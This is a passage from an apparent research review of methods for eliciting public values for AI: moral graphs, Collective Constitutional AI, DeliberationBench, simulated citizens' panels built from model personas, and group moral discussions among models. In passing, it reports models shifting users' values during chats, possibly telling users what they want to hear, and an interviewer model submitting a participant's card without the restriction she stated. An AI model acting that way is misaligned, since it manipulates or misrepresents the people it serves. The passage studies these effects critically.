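To look for agreement across party lines, the institute searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different cards but both judged a third card wiser than either of those, and found many. This shows that such agreement happens but not how common it is, because the institute searched only for successes. The figures on contested edges are more informative. Of 71 potential edges with enough votes, the researchers dropped only 2 because participants disagreed about the direction.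 Klingefjord and colleagues also used a model to rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, and found that people with more ideological openings felt just as well represented.

Participants agreed, for instance, that it is wise to help a confused person engage with her confusion instead of simply following her intuition, but they did not come to agree about abortion. The institute argues that slogans and party positions hide values that most people can relate to, and that disagreement shrinks once an interviewer finds those values. This is plausible for some slogans, but a person who says abortion is murder may be stating what she considers the most important fact about the case. The method's definition of a value excludes her claim from the graph, so some of the agreement results from what the procedure allows people to submit.

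Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether the values of people with relevant experience would rank highly without anyone choosing experts beforehand. A model identified 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one card on one question.

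### What endorsement can and cannot show

The one full interview in the paper shows how much an endorsement can leave out. The participant, a Christian, began by writing that abortion was murder. Asked for a personal experience, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith. The model drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

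She approved of this for Christians but said she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The model answered that the card was about her own values and ChatGPT's interactions with her. She refused again. When it asked whether the card was right for her own conversations, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The model thanked her and submitted the card without adding the restriction. But the institute wanted a graph that could train one model for everybody, so the card's actual use was broader than what she had agreed to. The winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasizes a person's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as progress beyond ideology. Someone who shares her original view might object that the discussion no longer considers the fetus.

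High endorsement rates make it unlikely that the model routinely invented values that participants found alien. But we can't tell from them whether a participant would have reached the same card without the model, or whether she would have rejected a different card from a different interview. In the notation introduced earlier, she has accepted one E, and we don't know which other Es she would have accepted if the researchers had changed q.

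People may be more critical when they have an alternative. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from. Three quarters preferred the chart based on a standard questionnaire, and the rest preferred the one a language model had inferred from their casual conversations. The model's chart was worse when a value had never come up in conversation. A similar blind choice between cards from two interviews would test the moral graph better than asking people whether they like the only card they have.

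There is also evidence that a conversation can change the values it is supposed to bring out. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. The prompt named no values and instructed the models to act as thinking partners without recommending a decision. Participants who had talked to any of the three models placed more weight on personal interests, relative to obligations and concern for others, than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.

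The effect had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. This is reassuring about people's lasting values, but less so for a method that records their values immediately after a chat. Participants' opinions of the models also didn't predict how much their priorities shifted, so someone who trusts the interviewer and likes the conversation may still have been influenced by it. The conversations Rahman and colleagues studied differ from the moral graph interviews, which may not push people in the same direction.

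Participants in the moral graph trial judged a procedure and some short texts without having used a model trained on the resulting graph. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### Where the prompts could change the graph

Language models carry out many of the steps between a participant's first answer and the final ranking. Participants can catch some errors, but they see only the questions, cards and stories that the models generate from their prompts.

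| Step | How a different prompt could matter | What participants can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asking about a role model instead of a past regret could bring out another value | Whether they recognize the value |
| Card wording | A warmer title or a broader summary could win more support | The text, which they can edit |
| Merging | A looser test of sameness would give fewer and vaguer cards | Whether the merged card represents them |
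| Choice of pairs and contexts | Some cards might never be compared | Only the pairs they see |
| Stories | A more moving story could win approval for the same change | Whether the person seems wiser |

The stories are the greatest concern because GPT-4 wrote them from a prompt for changes that look like gains in wisdom. It could probably have written an equally appealing story about the opposite change, in which a dabbler dropped every hobby until a strict teacher gave her the discipline to learn the piano. Researchers could show each version to half of the participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the edge would depend more on the storytelling than on the participants' values.

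Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any other study that varies the prompts for moral graph elicitation and measures how the graph changes. We therefore don't know how much the prompts affect the graph.

The method's designers warned in their 2023 proposal that the model might "lead the witness" and even plant values that serve the people running the system. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants, and they hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from participants' chats. That would help, although a model might still choose which real stories to show. The institute also hopes that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph while people check its reasoning. It says this would work only if the AI could not produce good-sounding arguments for arbitrary changes. The test with reversed stories would be a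 modest check on whether GPT-4 already fails that condition.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three creators of the moral graph, offers a more general defense. It argues that no method of asking people about values is neutral, because there are endless questions one could ask and choosing among them requires some theory of what values are. It is therefore better to state the theory openly. This answers the complaint that the method relies on Taylor's definition, but it doesn't show whether two prompts that follow the definition equally well would produce the same graph. Edelman and colleagues also object to storing values as free text, partly because it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Cards drafted by a model have the same problem, even if their format keeps out slogans.

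Later use of the method seems limited. In 2024 the team was training a model on a new, larger graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a grant that raised $5,550 to train an openly available model, and says the next step is to create artificial training data. Edelman and colleagues still use the original trial as their main example and acknowledge that structured models of value have "few existing implementations". CoVal is a separate, later dataset of public views about how AI should behave. OpenAI warns the dataset's users that different prompts, populations and ways of combining answers lead to different scoring guides and scores.

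### Collective Constitutional AI

A simpler way to consult the public is to let people write principles and vote on them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, did this in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

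The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree with it by the same estimate for the other group. If the estimates are 90% and 80%, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723, so this statement would narrowly miss it. If both estimates are 86%, the score is about 0.74 and the statement is included. The rule therefore favors principles that both groups accept over those popular with only one.

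The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the final 75 principles. Their concepts and values overlap by roughly half with those in the company's own constitution, but the public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

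Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

In this process, participants wrote their statements without a language model, and the researchers made the corresponding decisions by hand. For example, they set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They discuss these choices and suggest that future studies test how much such choices matter. Participants also had to vote on other people's statements before adding their own, which could have influenced what they wrote.

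Klingefjord and colleagues argue that some of the principles are too vague to guide a model, which seems right for "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." A values card gives more guidance, but the extra detail comes partly from the model that wrote it. Collective Constitutional AI also involves less reflection. Participants could read and vote on one another's statements but did not discuss them, and Huang and colleagues think discussion might have produced a more considered result. In the terms used earlier, the votes are closer to a record of V than of E.

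Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis consultations for comparison, each with 300 Americans. Moral graph participants gave more favorable answers than Polis participants to every relevant survey question. The survey compared the two experiences as a whole, so it can't separate the benefit of the graph from the pleasure of being interviewed patiently.

### Comparing chats with deliberative polls

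*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares changes in people's views after a chat with a model to the changes produced by deliberative polls, in which citizens deliberate and can question competing experts. The polls provide an outside standard for judging whether the chat improved people's views, which satisfaction surveys don't measure.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes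 on average.

About 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said the chat had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average individual change was 0.94 points for the general political questions and 1.30 for the questions about chatbots. Some of this change is probably ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, but views shifted significantly more than in the travel group.

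The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). In the travel group, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). This suggests that the similarity came from discussing the topic rather than from merely talking to a chatbot.

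These results give some support to the idea that relevant facts and arguments push people in similar directions even when the form of discussion differs, but they fall well short of convergence as defined earlier. A small p-value indicates that an association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two processes could still lead people to different views. The comparison also uses average changes on each proposal, and two processes could raise average support for a wealth tax by the same amount while persuading different people.

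The spread of opinion did differ, narrowing in the original polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points, but growing by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the chats. That increase was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the chats. One possible explanation, which Hewitt and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that models tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. Another possibility is that people in a deliberative poll move closer together because they have to deal with one another, which a private chat doesn't require.

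Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models influenced participants' opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of the conversation. The similar results are less reassuring than six independent confirmations would be, because earlier research found that the political leanings of different models are highly correlated.

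Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to reproduce the polls' results, because experts still have to decide what goes into the briefing materials, the facts may have changed since the polls, and a model could sometimes give better information than a poll did.

They also kept the prompt almost constant. In the policy discussions, the system prompt only told the model not to reveal its name or maker. Participants received a suggested opening message, which they could edit, asking the model to be a discussion partner. The experiment therefore compares models under the same minimal instructions. It does not show whether a model told to challenge people's reasons, or to question them as the moral graph interviewer did, would have moved opinion in the same direction.

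## Simulated publics compared with real ones

The moral graph and DeliberationBench both rely on real people, who state their own views and can reject a model's suggestions. Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested simulating the people as well. Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, worried about how many value questions chatbots face, such as whether to refuse a particular joke or how to answer someone who asks about abortion. Convening a mini-public, a reasonably representative panel of citizens, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could do it for millions of questions. At 2023 prices, a language model could simulate dozens of hours of discussion for a dollar.

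### Leike's proposal

The process has four steps:

1. Collect questions about values that a chatbot has to answer.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the discussions and decisions.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their conclusions into an answer.

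Participants would write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike thought demographic data would be a poor substitute, because people in the same demographic group often disagree. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that would start a simulated mini-public to discuss whether the reply was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public objected to the reply, the case could go to human reviewers, and real people would still make the important decisions.

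Leike presented this as a step toward CEV, but the model would imitate people as they are, not as they would be after much more thought. When people changed their minds, someone would have to record new deliberations and retrain the model, so the system's moral progress could be no faster than theirs. Making the simulated people smarter might speed this up, but education and critical thinking often change real people's values, and Leike didn't know how to improve the simulated people's thinking without also changing their values. Railton had raised a similar worry about full information.

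Leike also proposed ways to check the simulation. The original participants could rate how well the model represented them. A better but more expensive test would compare the decisions of simulated and real mini-publics on the same questions. He also suggested rerunning each simulation with different participants (changing V) or a different rule for combining their votes (changing P) to see how much the decision changes.

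Later researchers have tried simpler versions that skip the recorded deliberations and give an ordinary language model a persona. Their results can't refute the full proposal, but they show how much the training in step 3 would have to improve.

### Training a model on simulated citizens

In 2025, researchers studying whether language models have coherent preferences used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained another model on the assembly's votes. They took the citizens' profiles from US census data, including age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state, and randomly assigned each citizen to be a Democrat or a Republican. For each of 12,746 questions, six simulated citizens chose between two outcomes. The outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak.

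The share of the six who chose the first outcome became the training target, p. If m is the trained model's probability of choosing that outcome, training tries to minimize

−p log m − (1 − p) log(1 − m)

This is lowest when m equals p, so if four of the six citizens prefer the first outcome, the model should learn to choose it two thirds of the time.

The researchers trained a small Llama model on 80% of the questions. On the rest, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. The model had therefore learned the assembly's preferences and applied them to new questions. But the researchers did not compare the assembly with real citizens, and the assembly's members voted without discussion.

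Six votes are also a noisy measure. If 60% of a population prefers an outcome, a random group of six will have a majority against it about 18% of the time and will tie another 28% of the time. Training on thousands of questions should average out much of this noise, but it can't remove a bias that all the simulated citizens share. The prompt may have added such a bias, because it told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This may have sensibly corrected the model's usual leanings, but other instructions would probably have produced different votes, and the trained model would have learned those instead.

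### Do simulated citizens share the public's opinions?

A simulation of a deliberating public needs members who start with roughly the right opinions and then influence one another. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested both conditions in South Korea, using six models run between August and October 2026.

One study began with 640 synthetic Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. With the main model, GPT-6 Sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of the real public by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. For example, 98% of personas chose looser income limits on home loans over more priority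 housing for newlyweds and parents, compared with 53% of the real public.

The personas' answers were also too alike. Jang and colleagues gave them the original questionnaire, which offered more options and asked for a first and second choice. Two personas with the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two similar real people.

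The personas did not reliably show which groups are more favorable to a policy, though they might still have been useful if they had. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. They did no better on the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, with 14 right and 19 wrong. For instance, personas aged 60 and over were the age group least in favor of stricter environmental penalties, while real people of that age were more in favor than those in their twenties. The other models had average gaps of 23 to 31 points per question, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons.

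Jang and colleagues then removed parts of the persona to see what each part contributed. The table shows the percentage choosing the first position on three of the questions.

| Question (first position) | Full persona | Demographics only | "Korean citizen" | No persona | Real public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate strategy (adapt to floods and heat) | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Climate technology (solar and wind) | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
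| Environmental policy (stricter penalties) | 43 | 38 | 16 | 18 | 54 |
| Average gap on all eight questions | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | |

Adding demographic details slightly reduces the average gap between the simulated and real publics, and adding a life story doesn't reduce it further. But the life story lowered support for solar and wind from 76% to 12%, and switching to the original questionnaire raised it to 94%. The average error can therefore stay stable even when the prompt has large effects, because some answers move closer to the public's while others move away. The life stories were also synthetic, so they only weakly test Leike's suggestion that real people describe the convictions behind their views.

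### Discussion with nobody else in the room

For the second condition, Jang and colleagues put the personas in rooms of six, usually with three on each side. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything the others had said. A private survey recorded each agent's position before the discussion and after each round. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, and most of the evenly split rooms ended with a clear majority. Two other AI models rated the exchanges as respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points.

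In the control condition, a "sealed monologue", each agent spoke as often as in the discussions but saw only its own earlier remarks. Final support for each position was nearly the same as in the discussions. The table shows the average number of GPT-6 Sol agents, out of six, who supported the first position at the end. Each of these rooms began with three supporters of that position.

| Question | Discussion | Sealed monologue |
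|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Environmental penalties | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate strategy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Climate technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Education and care | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Form of economic support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was reliably smaller than half an agent. The other agents still had some influence. With GPT-6 Sol, individual rooms' results differed by 0.32 agents more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, mostly on environmental penalties, the question that divided the personas most evenly. Sampling variation alone does not explain the drift toward one side, because when the researchers repeated the survey without letting agents speak, 16% of answers changed but the rooms stayed close to an even split.

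The starting positions didn't matter much either. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split all ended close together. This comes close to convergence as defined earlier, and could easily be mistaken for evidence that reflection leads to the right answer wherever people start. On five of the seven questions, however, the real public's position lay outside the range of these end points. The agents usually moved toward the side that most personas had picked in the original survey. So E depended mainly on the model and very little on V.

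When Jang and colleagues added one line to the prompt reminding agents at the start which side they supported, at most 1% of GPT-6 Sol agents changed sides, compared with about half without the reminder. In the other models, the reminder reduced the figure from between 40% and 50% to between 1% and 27%. Hiding an agent's own earlier remarks when surveying it restored much of the switching, but hiding an ally's remarks did not. The agents may have been trying to stay consistent, may have persuaded themselves, or may have read the reminder as an instruction, and the experiment does not show which. A researcher who used only one version of the prompt could conclude either that deliberation changes half of people's minds or that it changes almost nobody's.

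### A real decision about two reactors

In 2017, a South Korean committee asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panelists who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session. These percentages leave out undecided panelists, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the start and only 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%.

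Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each agent's prompt included the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then held discussions in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming among those who chose a side.

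| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

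All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. In five of them, reading the summaries lowered support for resuming, whereas information had slightly raised it in the real panel. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen came close to the panel's 59.3% at that stage, but only because they had started too high and were falling, so a comparison at that stage alone would have made them look accurate.

The agents ranked groups more accurately than they had in the national surveys, perhaps because their profiles now included a political party. Where real groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models identified the more favorable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates of support within each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

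A forecaster who assumed no change in the split would have predicted 57.0% and missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the best simulated discussion missed it by 10.1 points. In another version, the researchers told agents which side their real counterparts had originally chosen. The errors fell to between 5.4 and 16 points, mostly because agents adopted that side. Of those who had preferred the other side after reading the summaries, 88 to 100% ended on the side named in the prompt. Copying people's first answers works well when the totals barely move, as in this poll, but it doesn't show how deliberation changes minds.

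When asked directly, all six models correctly reported that the real panel had recommended resuming. To test whether this recall affected the results, Jang and colleagues gave the plant and nearby places fictional or generic names and removed the date. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6 Luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, although the arguments were the same. We can't count the whole fall as a framing effect, because replacing the real name changed the wording and may also have removed a cue to the outcome.

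A further test varied only the stated source of an argument. Each agent saw a statement against its current position, labeled as its own last remark, an expert's or another participant's, or given no label. Among GPT-6 Sol agents, 93% switched sides when the statement was labeled as their own, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, fewer agents switched when the statement was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. It can be reasonable to trust an expert more than a stranger, but it is harder to justify finding an argument much weaker just because a fellow participant made it. People who did so would gain little from deliberating together.

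The real 2017 session had expert presentations, time for questions and moderators, while the simulated agents had only two short summaries and three rounds of brief remarks. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A longer process or a model that reasons before answering might do better. But the simplified procedure can't explain why agents who held a discussion ended up within nine points of agents who talked only to themselves.

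### More hostile after balanced information

America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, brought together 526 American voters. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave language models personas based on these voters, each with 13 attributes, and asked them the poll's questions with and without balanced briefing materials. Five questions asked for agreement, on a scale from 0 to 10, with statements about people in the other party. Most of the statements were negative, such as that "those people" don't know enough, so agreement roughly measures hostility.

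Hostility fell by 0.21 points among the real participants but rose by 0.50 among those simulated with GPT-5.1. The rise occurred among simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points, five to seven times as much as in real people. With DeepSeek V3, it barely changed. GPT-5.1's simulated answers moved in the opposite direction from real people's on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions.

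Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models follow a stereotype of the persona instead of responding to the information, which they call "self-sycophancy". They tested this by naming the parties. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less hostile to their own (−1.09), as the theory predicts. Gemini's personas moved by −0.34 toward the other party and +0.42 toward their own. They attribute Gemini's result to a stereotype of loyalty to one's own party, but if a positive number still means more hostility, the result looks more like disloyalty.

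The most revealing test replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Compared with these articles, the political briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points with GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 with Gemini. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. This seems right, but the irrelevant articles also reduced hostility more than three times as much as the deliberative event did in people, so part of the effect of any briefing in this experiment may come simply from putting a long text before the question.

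The voters had also talked to one another and questioned experts, so their change of 0.21 points isn't the effect of reading alone. When Wali and Tayyab added discussion between agents, GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way on one of the five questions instead of four, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change, so a fix for one model may make another worse. Gemini no longer moved the wrong way on any question when the persona came before the briefing instead of after it, but its average change was still more than five times the human one.

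### Polite discussion among similar agents

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) asks whether groups of models reason well together, even if they don't predict a particular public's verdict. The study used 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations. The agents deliberated in two thirds of the runs, and in the rest they answered the survey twice without deliberating.

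By the usual measures of good discussion, such as giving reasons and showing respect, the agents scored 2.94 out of 4, close to the 2.98 of a European deliberative poll. But Flechtner argues that good manners are not enough, and uses a second measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, let c be the correlation between their ratings and p the correlation between their rankings. Then

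DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |c − p|

The index is high when two people agree about the options to the same degree that they agree about what matters, even if that degree is low. Two neighbors who disagree about what matters in replacing a bridge (c = −0.5) and disagree equally about the options (p = −0.5) get a perfect score of 1. If they mostly agree about what matters (c = 0.6) but still rank the options differently (p = −0.2), they score −0.6, because their shared reasons don't lead to similar choices.

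In real assemblies, deliberation raised the index by about 0.10. Agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.03, and those told only to deliberate showed no reliable gain. The largest gain was on a local bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, though results for single topics are uncertain.

Five identical agents would also get a perfect score, so Flechtner measured how far apart the participants' answers were. The average distance between real participants was 18.8 before deliberation and 17.6 after. The agents started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human distance, and moved slightly further apart. Even groups that mixed models from different companies started at only about 9.5.

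In a small pilot of 60 deliberations, Flechtner tried to fix this with better personas. He sorted real participants into five clusters by their ratings of considerations and had a model write a profile of each cluster's outlook. Such profiles are closer to Leike's idea than lists of demographic facts are. They raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, possibly because each profile emphasized what made its cluster unusual. The clusters also varied widely in size, and on one topic a cluster of one person got one seat, as did a cluster of 14.

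The index did not improve. Agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas in real assemblies agreement about policies grew more. Flechtner reads this as models adjusting their values to fit their policy preferences, but the data don't show that, since agreement about considerations could rise for many reasons. The prompt is a simpler explanation for the unchanged preferences. It told each agent to adopt its viewpoint consistently in the discussion and the surveys, and the final survey reminded the agent of its earlier answers. An agent that followed these instructions would have been unlikely to change its answers, however good the arguments were.

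### What would a match with a real poll show?

If a future simulation matched a deliberative poll at every stage, with the same kinds of people changing their minds in response to the same arguments, we could use it to forecast what citizens would conclude after a few days of study and discussion. The forecast would help a government decide whether to convene a panel, but it wouldn't tell us what the citizens would value after ideal reflection.

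Real panels are short, and their organizers choose the briefing materials and the experts. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky's version of CEV extrapolates each person in three main directions: she knows more, considers more arguments, and understands and controls herself better. A deliberative poll provides a modest amount of knowledge and argument but little help with self-understanding. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred. Fred could spend three days learning facts about Steve without recognizing that motive.

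A match between simulated and real polls would support claims about ideal reflection only if the model stayed accurate when reflection went much further than it does in a poll. Longer citizens' assemblies could partly test this, but small errors might accumulate as reflection continued. If each round of simulated discussion moved opinion one point toward the model's own leaning, the error could easily go unnoticed after three rounds but would reach 30 points after 30.

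Mismatches are ambiguous too. A defender of the simulated reactor debates could say that real citizens would also have voted to halt construction if they had thought longer. The poll can't rule this out, because the panel's verdict wasn't ideal either. But the defender would need an independent reason to think that the agents reasoned better than the panel, and the controls suggest otherwise. The agents reached much the same conclusions without hearing anyone else, and they judged an argument by the name attached to it. These are faults by the reflecting person's own standards, and we can recognize them without assuming that any real public is right.

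Deliberative polls are still a useful benchmark for more modest purposes. Hewitt and colleagues could use them to assess chatbots because that requires only a legitimate process, not an ideal one. For simulated publics, polls can test whether a model predicts how people respond to information and to one another. A good test would use a poll whose result was not in the model's training data, compare the simulation with a simple forecast that nobody changes, include a sealed monologue, and allow for chance in the real result. With about 455 people choosing a side, as in the final Shin-Kori survey, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so a simulation that came within three or four points would have done as well as could reasonably be expected.

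Leike hoped eventually to replace each simulated deliberator with an AI system much smarter than the person but closely aligned with her. No real panel could then show whether the result was what she would have concluded or reflected the system's own preferences. New human deliberations would keep the simulation close to people's present values, but they couldn't confirm conclusions that people had not yet reached.

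Jang and colleagues, like Flechtner, think these systems would be better used to help people deliberate, for example by suggesting arguments or considerations they might have missed. The agents in the Korean experiments gave varied reasons for both sides. However, the surveys recorded the public's opinions and not its arguments, so Jang and colleagues could not check whether the agents had found the reasons that matter to real citizens.

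## Experiments in which models discuss moral questions with each other

Models can also discuss a moral question without representing any particular population. Researchers then have no poll to check the result against, so they compare it with the verdicts the same models give alone. If the two differ, the models may have found better reasons during the discussion. But they may also have conformed to one another, or the instructions and speaking order may have biased them toward one side.

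### Groups accept more direct harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models on standard moral dilemmas. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

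Groups were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm or a broken moral rule for a greater overall benefit. The shift appeared in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. There was no significant change in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

In personal dilemmas, discussion raised ratings by an average of 0.59 on a log-odds scale, which multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. For example, a model with a 30% chance of rating a decision 5 or higher on its own would have a 44% chance in a group. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly. The table applies the same calculation to each model's shift.

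| Model | Shift from solo to group (log-odds) | A 30% chance would become |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in triads) | 0.57 | 43% |

The results were much less uniform on a separate set of dilemmas that contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions. For actions, groups of Qwen3 and QwQ became more utilitarian and groups of Qwen2.5 became less so. For omissions, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 moved away from the utilitarian answer. Discussion therefore doesn't seem to make models more utilitarian in general.

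### Is the cause the same as in human groups?

Groups of people also become more utilitarian when they discuss dilemmas. Psychologists have proposed several causes, including lower stress and a feeling of connection with the group. A 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues tested whether human groups cared more about consequences, cared less about moral norms, or were less reluctant to act. It found that only their concern for consequences had changed.

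Keshmirian and colleagues gave their models the same kind of test, which varies whether an action has the best outcome and whether it breaks a norm. With all six models pooled, groups became significantly more favorable only to actions that had the best outcome and broke no norm, which resembles the human result. But the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of beneficial actions that broke a norm, while Llama 3.3 groups even became more accepting of some decisions with the worst outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that discussion makes some models less sensitive to norms and others more impartial, so the resemblance to human groups is superficial.

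The evidence for these causes is weaker than for the shift itself. The pooled result and the GPT-4.1 result are barely significant (p = 0.045 and 0.049), and the paper describes both positive and negative coefficients as increases. A second questionnaire measures impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to use direct harm. The paper reports that impartiality rose overall, but its table for individual models shows no significant rise in any of them and a significant fall in three. The same table shows that willingness to use direct harm rose in five models. If the signs in the table are reversed, impartiality did rise, but willingness to harm fell, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding. These data don't establish how the models differ from people, though they may well differ.

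### Did the agents find better reasons?

The paper includes one full discussion, about a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform a fatal experiment on one of a parent's two children and lets the parent choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will experiment on both. Two agents discussed whether choosing was acceptable, and their ratings, in order, were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. In their private reflections, one gave a 7 and the other a 6.

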